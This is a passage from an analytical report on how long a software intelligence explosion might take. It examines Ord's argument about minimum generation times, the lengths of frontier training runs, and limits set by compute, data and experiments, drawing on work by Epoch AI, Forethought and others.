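where ΔA_n is the gain from one cycle. The proof is short. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles fit in before any date, and finitely many finite gains can't make an infinite one. If the gains add up to a finite number, capability stays below some ceiling however many cycles there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date and carry capability past every level.

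Growth is singular only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough for the total time of all the cycles to stay finite. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly but without limit, so growth is not singular. If the nth cycle takes 1/2^n years, the total never exceeds one year.

Large gains per cycle can't make up for a generation time that falls too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, every cycle multiplies capability by 2^A, which is far faster than exponential growth, but the nth cycle takes 1/n years, so capability doesn't reach infinity in finite time. In another, the nth cycle adds only 1/n, but the cycles shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and growth is singular. If no cycle can be shorter than 30 days, at most 12 fit into a year, and growth can't be singular however much capability each cycle adds.

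The same holds for Ord's smooth equation with a delay of one generation time, T:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

If training delays progress by at least T days, the pace during the first T days depends only on values from before the start. Those values are finite, so capability is still finite at the end of that period. The same reasoning applies to each later period of T days, so capability stays finite at every date. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the delay shrinks to zero fast enough.

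### The older models

Ord builds on a small literature by computer scientists on how AI might speed up improvements in computer hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once AI systems matched the whole community of computer scientists, twice as much research would be going on and the cost would halve in two years. In Ord's simplified version, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last (2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on), so speed becomes infinite after four years.

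Solomonoff's own equations also include money:

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = a·c

Here c is the size of the research community, including AI, x is the computing power a dollar buys, R is yearly spending on AI researchers, and a is a constant set by the four-year trend. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much AI research capacity as the entire human research community has. He calculated that infinity comes after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01.

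He wrote that infinite results usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the middle case. One reason the equations would break down is that they allow no time for developing and building new hardware. In them, computing gets cheaper as soon as research makes that possible.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff gave a reason why λ might be above 1 after all. Human researchers share ideas through slow channels such as speech, whereas the parts of one large machine could quickly access all the information in the others. A machine with n times the capacity might therefore be much more than n times as productive.

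Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the weakest feedback that still produces a singularity, meaning growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. In his model, computers add to the world's knowledge, and knowledge makes computers more powerful. Growth is only exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but there is a singularity if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. He had expected that cases between these two would not produce one.

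Four years later, Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that if dx/dt = x^(1+1/N) and x starts at 1, x reaches infinity at t = N. This is the rule from the simple models, in which the time left is N divided by the current growth rate, so an exponent barely above 1 only postpones infinity. But if dx/dt = x(1 + log x), x grows faster than any exponential and does not reach infinity in finite time. Squaring the factor in brackets makes it do so.

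So even a smooth equation allows growth to keep accelerating without becoming infinite in a finite time, though only in a narrow range of cases. Ord shows that once each cycle has a minimum length, all accelerating growth is like this.

### Ten cycles

To see how a fixed training time affects the length of an intelligence explosion, suppose the research in the first cycle takes 200 days, and in each later cycle takes half as long as in the one before. In each cycle, training starts only after the research ends.

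| Training step | First cycle | Tenth cycle | Ten cycles | Twenty cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 days | 9 hours | 400 days | 400 days |
| 100 days, halving each time | 300 days | 14 hours | 600 days | 600 days |
| Fixed at 30 days | 230 days | 30 days | 700 days | 1,000 days |
| Fixed at 100 days | 300 days | 100 days | 1,400 days | 2,400 days |

If research and training times both keep halving, the second ten cycles take less than a day in total. If each training run instead takes a fixed 100 days, those ten cycles take about 1,000 days, almost all of it training, so faster research hardly shortens them.

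Over a few cycles, the length of the first training run can matter more than whether later runs get shorter. If every run takes 30 days, the first six cycles finish sooner than they would if the first run took 100 days and each later run took half as long as the one before. With halving, the total time is shorter only from the seventh cycle on.

The steady halving of research time is an assumption too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, cautions that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next. It adds that checking whether a change is really an improvement may take more resources as systems advance. If such checks can't speed up, they limit how short a cycle can get, just as a fixed training run does.

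### Acceleration with a fixed generation time

The table shows how long the cycles take, but the pace of progress also depends on how much each one achieves. Doubling time combines the two:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings in that generation

If a 100-day cycle doubles software efficiency once, the doubling time is 100 days. If the same cycle brings four doublings, the doubling time is 25 days. Doubling time can therefore shrink towards zero while generation time, the length of the cycle, stays the same. Ord warns against confusing the two, because a falling doubling time means that growth is faster than exponential, but only generation time determines whether growth can be singular.

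A fixed generation time therefore doesn't prevent acceleration, but it can delay the result a great deal. Take Chan and colleagues' exponent of 1.39 and suppose that research initially adds 1% of the starting efficiency per day. In the smooth equation, efficiency reaches infinity after 256 days. In the stepped version, the AI researchers stay the same throughout a cycle and improve only at the end of it. The time until efficiency has grown a million-fold, which is Davidson and Houlden's rough requirement for a Superintelligent AI Researcher, is then:

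| Generation time | Cycles needed | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (smooth equation) | – | about 255 days |
| 30 days | 15 | 450 days |
| 100 days | 8 | 800 days |

If every cycle takes 100 days, the process takes about three times as long. Growth is still explosive, because later cycles improve efficiency much more than early ones. The first of the eight cycles doubles efficiency, and the last multiplies it by 74.

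Gains that large from a single generation may not be realistic, because the researchers would have to find six doublings' worth of improvements without using any of them to improve themselves along the way. If every 100-day generation only doubled efficiency, as the first does, a million-fold gain would take 20 generations, or 2,000 days, which is 2.5 times as long as when the gains grow. The forecast therefore depends on whether the gain per generation grows, as well as on the minimum generation time.

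### Ord's phases

Ord considers it plausible that each generation improves AI by a roughly constant factor while the generation time falls to some minimum. An intelligence explosion would then go through four phases:

- **Human pace.** People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the rate they can sustain.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
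- **Fast steady growth.** The generation time has reached its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but with a much shorter doubling time.
- **Levelling off.** AI approaches a ceiling and progress slows.

The ceiling may be far below the limits of intelligence. It could be, for example, the best that any neural network can do with a given amount of computation. If each generation added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear.

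In this picture, the smooth models describe only the acceleration phase. The total duration depends on how far the generation time can fall and how far away the ceiling is, but Ord's paper estimates neither. There also may not be much of an acceleration phase. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said it was unclear whether progress would accelerate before levelling off, even if AI could replace all the human skills involved.

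In the ten-cycle example, if each cycle brings the same gain, progress can speed up only as much as the cycles shorten. With training fixed at 100 days, the cycle falls from 300 days to 100, so progress speeds up threefold and then stays at that pace. With training fixed at 30 days, it speeds up almost eightfold. Neither case reaches the tenfold pace at which Chan and colleagues stop measuring time.

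### How much infinity matters

Hardly anyone expects AI capabilities to become infinite, and in some cases a theorem about infinity has little practical importance. Suppose the first cycle takes 100 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. The cycles add up to 1,000 days, so growth is singular. If the nth cycle takes 100/n days, growth is not singular, but about 12,000 cycles have finished by day 1,000. Even if each improved efficiency by only 1%, efficiency would have risen by a factor of more than 10^50. Some physical limit would have stopped both processes long before then, so the mathematical difference between them would not have mattered.

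A minimum generation time of 30 days matters far more, because it allows at most 33 cycles in those 1,000 days. For estimating how long an explosion would take, Ord's claim that the loop has a minimum length is therefore more useful than the exact borderline between singular and other growth. Ord similarly conceded in the interview with 80,000 Hours that the exact shape of the curve may be moot if AI levels off soon, and said that it matters a great deal whether a doubling takes a week or a decade.

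Progress can be drastic even at a steady pace. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. How soon society must cope with far more capable AI therefore depends at least as much on the speed of the third phase as on the shape of the second.

A forecast that software efficiency will become infinite by some date also doesn't imply that AI will surpass people at everything by then, because a measure can become infinite while the ability behind it remains limited. For example, if an AI stops making mistakes, the average time it works before making one becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%. Ord expects that something similar could be true of software efficiency. Even with unlimited effective computation, today's designs might not master tasks whose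 answers can't be graded automatically.

### Loops that need no training run

Eth and Davidson's suggestion that research could shift to improvements that don't need long training runs also applies here. According to Ord, a loop in AI research can take decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, months for better main training runs, or seconds for better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools and work in steps. If the seconds-long loop could sustain the explosion, a 100-day minimum for training would hardly matter.

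Ord doubts that the shortest loops can go far by themselves, but offers no measurements, so the question remains open.

The short loops could speed up progress a lot even if Ord is right. Suppose every new model allows two further doublings of efficiency through better scaffolding and other quick changes before the gains run out. A 100-day generation then brings three doublings instead of one, and efficiency doubles every 33 days on average. That is about four times as fast as the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, even with no reduction in training time.

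### What early measurements can show

Ord warns that forecasters can't tell from the early stages whether growth is singular unless they make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether it is singular depends on the curve's entire future course, and measurements cover only a short piece of it.

Suppose AI capability is growing by 10% a month, and a month later by 20% a month. In the simple models' growth equation, the time left before capability becomes infinite halves whenever the growth rate doubles, so that point would be one month away. But the growth rate might instead be rising by ten percentage points every month. It would then be 30% after another month, and growth would keep accelerating without capability ever becoming infinite. A third measurement would distinguish these two curves, but other curves would fit all three points, and real measurements of AI capability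 are much rougher than these.

Measuring the generation time directly has the same limitation. If the first cycle takes 100 days and each later cycle is 10% shorter than the one before, the tenth takes 39 days. If the nth cycle instead takes 100/n days, the tenth takes only 10. An observer who had seen ten cycles of each would probably expect only the second process to reach infinity, but only the first does. The observer also couldn't detect a minimum cycle time that the process had not yet reached.

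Early acceleration also doesn't show how long the acceleration will last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a model in which the room for improvement shrinks as AI approaches the limit of the current research paradigm. Improvements can amplify one another for a time, but near the limit the difficulty of research grows faster than AI's ability to do it, and the amplification stops. A major scientific advance could move the limit and restart the amplification.

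Early measurements are still useful. If a 1% improvement in AI raises the pace of progress by more than 1%, Ord treats this as limited evidence that growth may become singular, and a smaller rise as limited evidence against it. Ord also wants to know whether that response is strengthening or weakening, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. One proposal in the paper is to require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and for post-training by reinforcement learning.

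## How long frontier training takes and what could shorten it

Outsiders rarely know exactly how long a company spent training a model, so forecasters rely on estimates. The most systematic ones come from Epoch AI, which looked at language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training computation at release. It had training times for 38 of them. It fitted a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date and found that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

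GPT-3's run in 2020 took two weeks, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4, released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days, as Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took only about two months in 2024, on around 16,000 chips, according to Longterm Wiki, so individual runs can differ a lot from the trend. The record also has gaps, since *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a related Epoch AI analysis, had estimates of both computation and training time for only 19 of 42 frontier models.

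### Why a run can be too long

Hardware and training methods improve during a training run, so a company that starts very early commits itself to old methods, and a rival that starts later can overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can usefully last.

Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a deadline D, and starts training at time S. The effective computation it gets is

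P(S) × (D − S)

where P(S) is what one day of training yields with the hardware and methods available at the start. If P grows at rate g, waiting another day loses one day of training but makes every remaining day more productive by the fraction g. The loss and the gain cancel when the length of the run is

L = 1/g

The faster AI progresses, the shorter the longest worthwhile run. Sevilla and colleagues got very different limits depending on which kinds of progress they counted:

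| What improves over time | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and training methods | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| All three, if the company can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |
| All three, if it can't | 6.5 months |

Growing budgets shorten the limit because a company that waits can afford more chips. If it can add chips during a run, that reason to wait largely disappears. It still has to choose a training method at the start, so better methods remain a reason to wait.

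Sevilla and colleagues think the real limits are probably lower than these figures. Companies that rent chips have a reason to start later and use more chips for a shorter time, and uncertainty about future progress makes long commitments less attractive. Hardware also fails during long runs. Meta's engineers reported that such failures kept them from training their OPT models for more than a day or two without interruption.

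Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer growth rates. It assumed that each year hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and training methods become three times as efficient. It left out growing budgets, since companies can probably add chips during a run. The resulting limit is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If frontier runs become 1.4 times as long each year, they would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

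Most of that uncertainty comes from the pace of software progress, which Epoch AI estimated at between twofold and sixfold a year. Chan and colleagues use an estimate of one doubling every 4.5 months, slightly above the top of that range. That estimate lowers the formula's limit to 5.6 months. Runs following the trend would have reached that length in early 2026, so they may already have stopped getting longer.

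The formula gives an upper limit, and companies may have good reasons to stop well short of it. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* uses data to dispute the limit. In reply, a defender of the theory still expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold, but concedes that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late.

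### The limit during an explosion

In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so a company gains from delaying a training run only if its methods improve in the meantime. The longest worthwhile run is 1.44 times the doubling time of software efficiency. That is 6.5 months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, about six weeks if it doubles every month, and 16 days at Davidson and Houlden's starting pace of one doubling every 11 days.

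This supports Eth and Davidson's view that run length is a compromise and would fall during an explosion. A company that only wanted the best model by a given date would keep shortening its runs as progress sped up. Each model would get less computation, but the formula shows that when progress is fast enough, better methods more than make up for this.

### Release dates are a poor guide

Release dates are much easier to observe than training times, and they suggest a very fast loop. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September and another in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) on 18 November. Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). On average, a new model came out every 16 days.

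These releases are closer to members of one family than to successive generations, so the gap of about two weeks between them is not a generation time. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, only one point more than the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon, and its main advantages were speed and price. A Google comparison table, reproduced on Willison's weblog, presents Carbon, Neon and a third model, Hydrogen, as options for different uses, with Carbon for the hardest long projects and Hydrogen for speed and everyday coding.

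Google's releases earlier in the year show the same problem. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that the company kept releasing small, cheap models while its flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Counting releases would have suggested fast progress while the frontier model was held up in testing.

The time between releases would not reveal the generation time, even if releases were regular and each was a real improvement. Suppose a company takes six months to develop a model but starts a new one every month. It would release a model every month, but what researchers learn from any one model would take six months to reach a successor. Release dates can also make the generation time look too long, because companies use new models internally first, so a model may already be helping to build its successor before it is released.

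An outsider can't measure generation time from release dates, because they don't show when a model started doing research or when a better model that it had helped to build took over.

Public statements can occasionally put rough bounds on the length of a training run. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* on 22 July 2026, Pichai (2026) said that Google had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4. (Pre-training is the main training run, before post-training.) The announcement of Argon came ten weeks later. If Argon came from that run, then training, post-training and preparation for release together took less than three months if the run began just before the call, or five or six months if it began in the spring. Either would be shorter than the seven and a half months that Epoch AI's trend implies for main training runs in late 2026, if the trend toward longer runs has continued.

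### Using efficiency for speed

Companies could already train older models very quickly. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's two-week run would take less than two hours on Colossus, a supercomputer built by the AI company xAI. Lee estimates that by December 2025 a single Microsoft data centre could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. Yet frontier runs got longer over this period because companies used the extra computing power and better training methods to build stronger models.

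AI developers do sometimes choose speed over a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that matching GPT-4.5's compute would have taken OpenAI longer, and that the company probably decided against it because of market pressure. Large gains from post-training let OpenAI make up for the smaller run. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale up post-training productively.

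GPT-5 shows that a frontier company can use less training computation and still release a better model. An intelligence explosion would require companies to do this repeatedly, cutting training time with every generation. One case is weak evidence of how often that would work.

### More chips for each run

A company could also shorten a run by spreading it over more chips, but the updates to the model's weights still have to happen one after another. If a run needs 100,000 updates and lasts 100 days, each update takes about 86 seconds. The company would have to complete each update in under nine seconds to finish in ten days, and in under one second to finish in one day.

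Using more chips can shorten each update by dividing its examples among them. But the chips have to exchange their results before the next update can begin. According to Longterm Wiki, adding chips increases the amount of data that must move between them each second, and eventually they end up waiting for one another.

The company can give each chip more work by using a larger batch, meaning more examples per update. At first this reduces the number of updates the model needs. Beyond a certain batch size, the extra examples are mostly redundant, so the run uses more computation without finishing much sooner.

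Companies have found ways to train a model on more chips than one data centre holds. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters of chips, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. But if the total stock of chips is fixed, giving more to training means taking them from other uses.

Final training runs use a small part of research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

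These shares let us roughly estimate how much concentrating chips could help. A tenth of a year's research spending pays for about five weeks' use of all the research chips. If OpenAI had put all those chips on its final runs, and the work had divided perfectly, the runs for all the models it released would have taken about five weeks in total. The total would have been about six weeks for Z.ai and 12 for MiniMax.

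So a company could shorten a three-month run considerably, but only by halting its experiments. During an explosion, those experiments would produce the improvements that made the next run worthwhile. Shortening the run to days would also require better training methods.

### Improving a model without retraining it

A company could use post-training, better prompts and better tools to improve a model without a new main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for this. Eth and Davidson report that a single such technique often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase.

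OpenAI has since provided a much larger test. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the gains in its flagship models came from post-training, especially more reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that progress can continue for a long time without a new main run.

It is weaker evidence for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, because much of the gain came from giving reinforcement learning more computing power, and a company can't keep doing that if its supply doesn't grow. Reinforcement learning now uses a large amount of computation. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, cites a disclosure by the coding company Cursor that its Composer 1.5 model used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training its base model. The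 article concludes that the same is true at frontier companies generally, but one coding model isn't enough evidence for that.

Frontier companies have also gone back to training new base models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pre-training. Pichai said that the next generation would need "much larger base models", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models*. Google would have had little reason to start its largest pre-training run so far if post-training alone could have kept it at the frontier. This fits Ord's suspicion that the short loops stop producing gains if the underlying model never changes, although 18 months is longer than many forecasts of a whole explosion.

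Post-training may not stay quick either. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish an attempt before it can learn whether it succeeded, so longer tasks slow training. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon needed about 36 minutes per task. If a company trained a model on tasks of that length and made 1,000 updates one after another, the attempts alone would take 25 days. The company could save time by updating the model before all the attempts had finished, or by making the model run faster. But learning to do research may require attempts that last days, because many research projects do.

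The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies moved from ever larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning on models they had already trained. Reinforcement learning is inefficient because a long attempt at a problem can use a great deal of computation but teach the model little more than whether its final answer was right.

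### Research during training

Doing research and training at the same time removes some of the delay. If final training runs use 10% to 23% of research computing over a year, most of the chips remain available for experiments, so research can continue while the next model trains.

Some of the findings may reach the model already in training. A reader's comment on *The longest training run* points out that developers regularly save a model's state during training and can resume from it with an improved learning method. This works for changes to the data or the learning procedure, but a fundamentally different network design usually requires a new run because the old weights don't fit it. Overlapping research with training therefore helps more when progress consists of many small improvements than when it depends on new designs.

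### How far the workarounds go

Eth and Davidson concluded in 2025 that having to train new systems would probably "delay an SIE [software intelligence explosion] rather than prevent it". They left the question open because every approach that avoids long training runs might fail or run out of gains. They also noticed that post-training was becoming longer and more important. OpenAI's 18 months with one base model have since strengthened the case for improving existing models. However, the return to larger base models is evidence against the idea that such improvements could sustain a whole explosion.

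Chan and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson and Eth, are more guarded. They "lack direct evidence on the extent to which time-intensive processes could bottleneck progress" and consider it unclear how far the workarounds can go. Their figure for the length of today's runs, three months or more, cites Epoch AI's analysis, so it is not independent support for Epoch AI's figure.

Companies could supply some of the missing evidence fairly easily, because they know when each run started and ended, which findings it included, and how soon the finished model began helping with research. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring reports on the extent to which training runs and experiments hold back progress.

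### Choosing a value for T

T, the initial training-run length, is the time it takes to train the first system that fully automates AI research. If companies reached that point with a model trained from scratch today, about 100 days would be a reasonable value for T. That is close to GPT-4's training time and consistent with what is known about Gemini 4. It may be a little short, though, because Epoch AI's trend points to longer runs and T also includes post-training, which has grown.

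A reasonable range for the length of a frontier training run is two months, as for Llama 3.1, to about six and a half months. The upper end is the longest worthwhile run on a fixed stock of chips if software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. A length of about nine months would be reasonable only if software progress were slower than recent estimates.

Thirty days is too short for a frontier model trained from scratch today. It could be right if post-training alone turned an existing model into the first fully automated researcher, or if software were already improving much faster by the time the decisive run began. The formula for a fixed stock of chips gives 30 days as the longest worthwhile run when software doubles every three weeks.

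Forecasters should therefore choose T based on how suddenly they expect automation to arrive. If AI takes over research gradually, software progress will already be fast when the last run before full automation begins, and companies will have reason to keep that run short. If automation arrives suddenly, the company will have planned that run while software was progressing at roughly today's pace. T could then be four or five months, even if software efficiency starts doubling every month as soon as the new system starts work.

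## How limits on compute, data and automation change the duration

Eth and Davidson treat retraining and the fixed amount of computing power for experiments as two major obstacles that could slow the loop. Other researchers point to limits on data, on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once, and on which tasks AI can take over.

A limit that lengthens every doubling by the same proportion shifts the date later without changing the shape of the curve. A limit that raises N flattens the slope, and one that stops doublings from getting shorter rules out an explosion.

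### Compute for experiments

How much a fixed stock of chips slows research depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add σ to the growth equation. They replace research effort with a combination of research compute K and labour L:

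F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. They then ask when software progress accelerates without limit if K is fixed and L grows with software efficiency.

If σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments well enough that the usual condition, r > 1, still applies. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Doubling labour alone then less than doubles research effort, and the condition becomes

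r × (1 − γ) > 1

With equal weights, r would have to be above 2, and nearly all the central estimates are lower. (Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already includes a deduction for fixed computing power, so it would be wrong to apply this condition to it as well.)

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however much labour AI supplies. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

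The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

But frontier models also grew, so a near-frontier experiment needed far more compute. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

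The two estimates use data from the same companies and years. They differ because a unit of computation got cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers need frontier-sized experiments or only computation.

The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort their estimates if the true ratio was constant, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

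The first estimate, 2.58, also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate them differently, it falls to 0.89, which makes an explosion implausible by their own conditions, even though they describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results.

### How much a ceiling matters

A ceiling may be too high to matter for a long time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same formula with equal weights, but expresses substitution as ρ (rho), which equals (σ−1)/σ. The next table gives the ceiling for several values of ρ, and the pace of progress the formula implies when labour has grown 1,000-fold, if that pace is proportional to research effort.

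| ρ | σ | Highest possible speed-up | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | r needed for progress still to accelerate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 5 times | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 10 times | 5 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1,000 times | 18 times | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 32 times | 2 |

Critics at Epoch AI used an estimate for US manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7, and concluded that an explosion would stop early. Forethought replies that such estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by several factors of ten. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, while the AI systems doing the research would also get smarter and faster. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress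 would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the company's best.

Forethought also finds the ceilings implausibly low. If ρ were −0.4, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress to only six times today's rate. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every piece of software involved, whereas a washing-machine factory offers few comparable savings. Industries also substitute more easily over longer periods, because they reorganize production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

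The most important reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow, and the condition is again r > 1 for any value of σ. But this doesn't help if researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest training run. More efficient methods make the experiments and the final run more productive by the same factor, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same.

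Forethought doubts that research depends on experiments close to the size of frontier training runs. Those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

On the other side, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a literature review and small tests by a University of Chicago team, who found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews. Some researchers regarded it as an engineering problem, and others as a possible physical barrier to explosive growth.

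Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It concludes that computing power is unlikely to block an explosion early on, because the pace of progress differs little across that range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table shows that ρ affects whether progress is still accelerating much earlier than that. With 1,000 times the labour, an r of 3 is enough for further acceleration if ρ is 0, but far too low if ρ is −0.2. In the latter case, progress would be ten times as fast as today but already slowing, unless experiments had come to need less compute.

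Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of an intelligence explosion despite compute limits. It defines an explosion as growth in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

A fixed supply of chips also limits the size of training runs, and some methods help mainly in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. In small runs of about 10^15 operations, an LSTM needed about six times as much computation to match a transformer. At 10^17 operations, it needed 28 times as much.

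Efficiency can therefore keep rising as one old discovery is used at ever larger scale. According to an estimate based on those experiments, training efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of that smaller gain would have come from switching to the transformer. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the research lab MIT FutureTech, attributes 91% of the gains at the 2025 frontier to innovations that depend on scale.

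If software would have progressed half as fast with a fixed amount of compute, r for a software explosion is also half as large. Chan and colleagues' 1.39 would fall to about 0.7, and Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1. Forethought accepts that this could very plausibly block an explosion. Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 already includes a correction of almost the same size.

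The correction is uncertain because it rests on a measurement of pre-training. Nobody has a comparable measurement for reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning seems to work poorly on small models and so may depend on scale too. Also, if each increase in computing power makes new methods worth using, an explosion that starts with far more chips than companies have now might produce many improvements that today's researchers can't find.

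### Data

Training AI models takes data as well as computation, and people produced most of the best data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this reliance on human data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

Software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and less data, so the feedback loop doesn't need a growing supply of data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment. This argument seems sound, provided that better methods keep reducing the need for data.

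Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now improve it by filtering text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building training tasks out of software that people wrote. These methods all rely on skills people already have. An AI that is better than every expert has to create better examples itself, which takes a lot of reasoning and uses scarce computing power. Forethought expects this to be possible, partly because hard problems are often easier to set and check than to solve.

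New techniques cause a further delay, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's AI learned about transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. No such material would exist for a replacement invented by an AI, and today's models learn too inefficiently to master a technique from a few papers. An AI that had matched human researchers on existing methods could therefore fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write a large body of training material about each one, but that takes time. The problem disappears once training methods let AI learn from as few examples as people do.

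The conclusion that progress would still accelerate also depends on the limits slowing it by about the same proportion at every stage. If every doubling takes 50% longer, each is still shorter than the last by the same proportion as before. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months to reach a tenfold pace would then rise to about 26 months. Forethought would be surprised if data limits more than doubled the length of an explosion, and doubling the 17 months would give 34.

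This premise is the weakest. If good data gets harder to create with each generation, the handicap grows and the slope changes. Suppose the growing difficulty adds a compounding 10% to the length of each doubling. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling then takes 84% as long as the last instead of 76%, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 25 months. If it added about a third each time, progress wouldn't accelerate at all.

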